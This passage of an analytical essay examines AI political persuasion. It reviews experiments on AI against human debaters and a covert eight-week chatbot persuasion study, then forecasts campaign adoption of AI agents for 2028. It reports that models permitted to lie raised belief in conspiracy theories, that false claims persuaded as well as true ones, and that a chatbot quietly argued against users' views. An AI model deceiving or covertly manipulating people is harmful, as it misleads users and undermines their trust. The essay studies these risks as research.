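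AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The AI wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

False claims worked about as well as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the other person felt lied to. Similarly, in a study of 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues found that models permitted to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. But telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less persuasive when they argued for the theory, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

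Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven AI models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign ads.

All of these experiments recruited participants, but voters have not agreed to spend 14 minutes with a campaign's chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third also had an unmodified chatbot, followed by one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent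 of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

The covert effect may have been small because economic policy seldom comes up when people ask a chatbot for help with something else. A company whose chatbot raised the subject itself might have a larger effect, but users might notice. The experiment also tests what someone who controls a popular chatbot could do, whereas campaigns don't control one and have to contact strangers.

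The number of strangers who reply is then more important than the AI's skill. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters about a policy and 2 percent of them stay for a real conversation. If each conversation worked as well as the open one in the experiment, 420 people would change their answer on that policy. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the campaign's effect faded at the same rate, about 60 of the 420 would still hold the new opinion, and not all of them would change their vote because of it. Text messages are also short, so a campaign that uses AI to send them loses much of the advantage AI had over the debaters. It could still hold thousands of conversations at once, each nearly as persuasive as one with a champion debater.

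The cost of reaching people also limits the savings from AI. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, once the cost of contact is included. This saving is useful to a campaign but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages.

So far nobody has shown that AI persuasion changed an election. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if such powerful technology worked outside experiments, there should be signs of it by now. After the midterms, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI in ads. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often deepfaked, won his Senate race in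 Texas.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and a one-point effect would be impossible to detect in a single result. But it still counts against the most alarming predictions, since a ten-point effect across many races would have been hard to miss.

Some kinds of harm don't require a lasting change in anyone's political opinions. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later, but a fake political fundraiser only needs to convince a victim until the payment goes through. False public comments likewise work by misleading a few officials about what the public thinks.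 It is therefore much safer to infer harm from use for fraud and fake participation than for election results.

### A forecast for November 2028

The AAPC figure for agents, 13 percent, can show how much the choice of past rate matters. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the log-odds of adoption rise by k each year. They start at −1.90 at the time of the survey, and the 2028 election comes 2.66 years later.

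If consultants adopt agents at the rate House candidates adopted websites (k = 0.29), the log-odds reach −1.90 + 0.29 × 2.66 = −1.13, which means 24 percent of consultants would be actively using agents. Consultants' daily use of AI rose faster, from 34 to 57 percent in a little over ten months, which gives k = 1.09. At that rate, the log-odds reach 1.00, or 73 percent.

Other reasonable assumptions change both results.

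| Starting assumption | Website rate | Recent AI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13% actively use agents | 24% | 73% |
| True share in March 2026 was between 8.5% and 17.5% | 17–31% | 63–79% |
| Only half of consultants will ever use agents | 22% | 43% |
| Count the 38% who had used agents at all | 57% | 92% |

The forecast is less certain than the table suggests, because the recent AI rate comes from only two surveys. Sampling error in that rate alone would widen the 73 percent forecast to a range of 44 to 91 percent.

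The 24 and 73 percent forecasts use the same survey, formula and date. They differ only in the first premise, the choice of which past tool to treat as similar, so more precise data on current use would barely narrow the gap. Averaging the two would give about 49 percent, which neither tool's history supports, and would hide the disagreement over which tool is the right comparison.

The recent AI rate seems the better starting point because it comes from the same profession adopting a closely related product. Agent use also appears to follow heavy chatbot use. In March 2026, 53 percent of daily AI users had used an agent, compared with 20 percent of other consultants. But letting software act on a client's accounts is a bigger step than asking a chatbot a question every day. Agent use in 2028 will still probably be closer to 73 percent than to 24 percent. By March 2027, the website rate implies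 about 17 percent and the AI rate about 31 percent, so another survey of the same size could probably show which rate fits better.

Neither figure is a misuse rate, because the survey counts a consultant whose agent files meeting notes the same as one whose agent runs fake accounts, and it leaves out covert operators. To estimate misuse from adoption, a forecaster needs the share of agent users who use agents to influence voters, and the share of those who do so deceptively. If these shares were 40 percent and 2 percent, the slow forecast would give about two misusers per 1,000 consultants and the fast one about six. But nobody has measured the second share. If it could be anything from 0.5 to 5 percent, the number of misusers could be anywhere from zero or one to about fifteen, so uncertainty about this share affects the estimate more than the speed of adoption does.

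### How earlier forecasts did

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* that the diffusion and impact of persuasive AI would "likely take several years." This has been right so far about the impact on public opinion, but first use came sooner than the forecast suggested, as a covert site was publishing AI-written text by September 2023. "Several years" is also vague enough to be hard to prove wrong. In her pessimistic scenario for five years ahead, states could easily fake the majority view online. The covert operations that investigators have found suggest this has not happened, since most of those with published ratings had small audiences.

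Barnes also correctly argued that the main limit on persuasion is how much personal attention people get, and that AI would matter most if people spent a lot of time with it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, another early essay, predicted that such tools would improve gradually and slowly while defenses improved too. That forecast seems too slow for the tools, which now beat champion debaters, but about right for their effect on society.

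Many people in the campaign business predicted a race to adopt AI in 2024 for everything from content to emails, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Most Political Consultants Are Using AI, Study Finds*. They were right about the direction but perhaps one election early. After the election, only 9 percent of consultants said AI had played a very significant role, and 43 percent called its role minimal. A year later, 76 percent thought AI had played at least a moderate role over the previous year, up from 52 percent.

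In *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) predicted in October 2025 that the gap between the parties would widen until AI was "predominantly used by one political side." They were right about ads that voters could recognize as AI-made. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project attributed 83 percent of spending on such ads to the Republican side and 14 percent to the Democratic side, a slightly bigger imbalance than in May. But the prediction was wrong about AI use in general, since almost half of Democratic consultants were using AI daily by March 2026 and the gap between the parties had hardly changed in a year. Schneier and Sanders also thought that the leading side could gain a systematic advantage if AI worked even partly as promised. Republicans lost heavily in the midterms, though that is weak evidence of whether AI helped them.

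Forecasts of what AI can do, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

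Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent.

Both reviews concern capabilities, so they help predict when a new tool will become available, but not how long campaigns will take to use it. Someone who learns from Todd that AI usually arrives sooner than expected should predict an earlier availability date. Shortening the adoption lag as well would repeat the mistake campaign professionals made about 2024.
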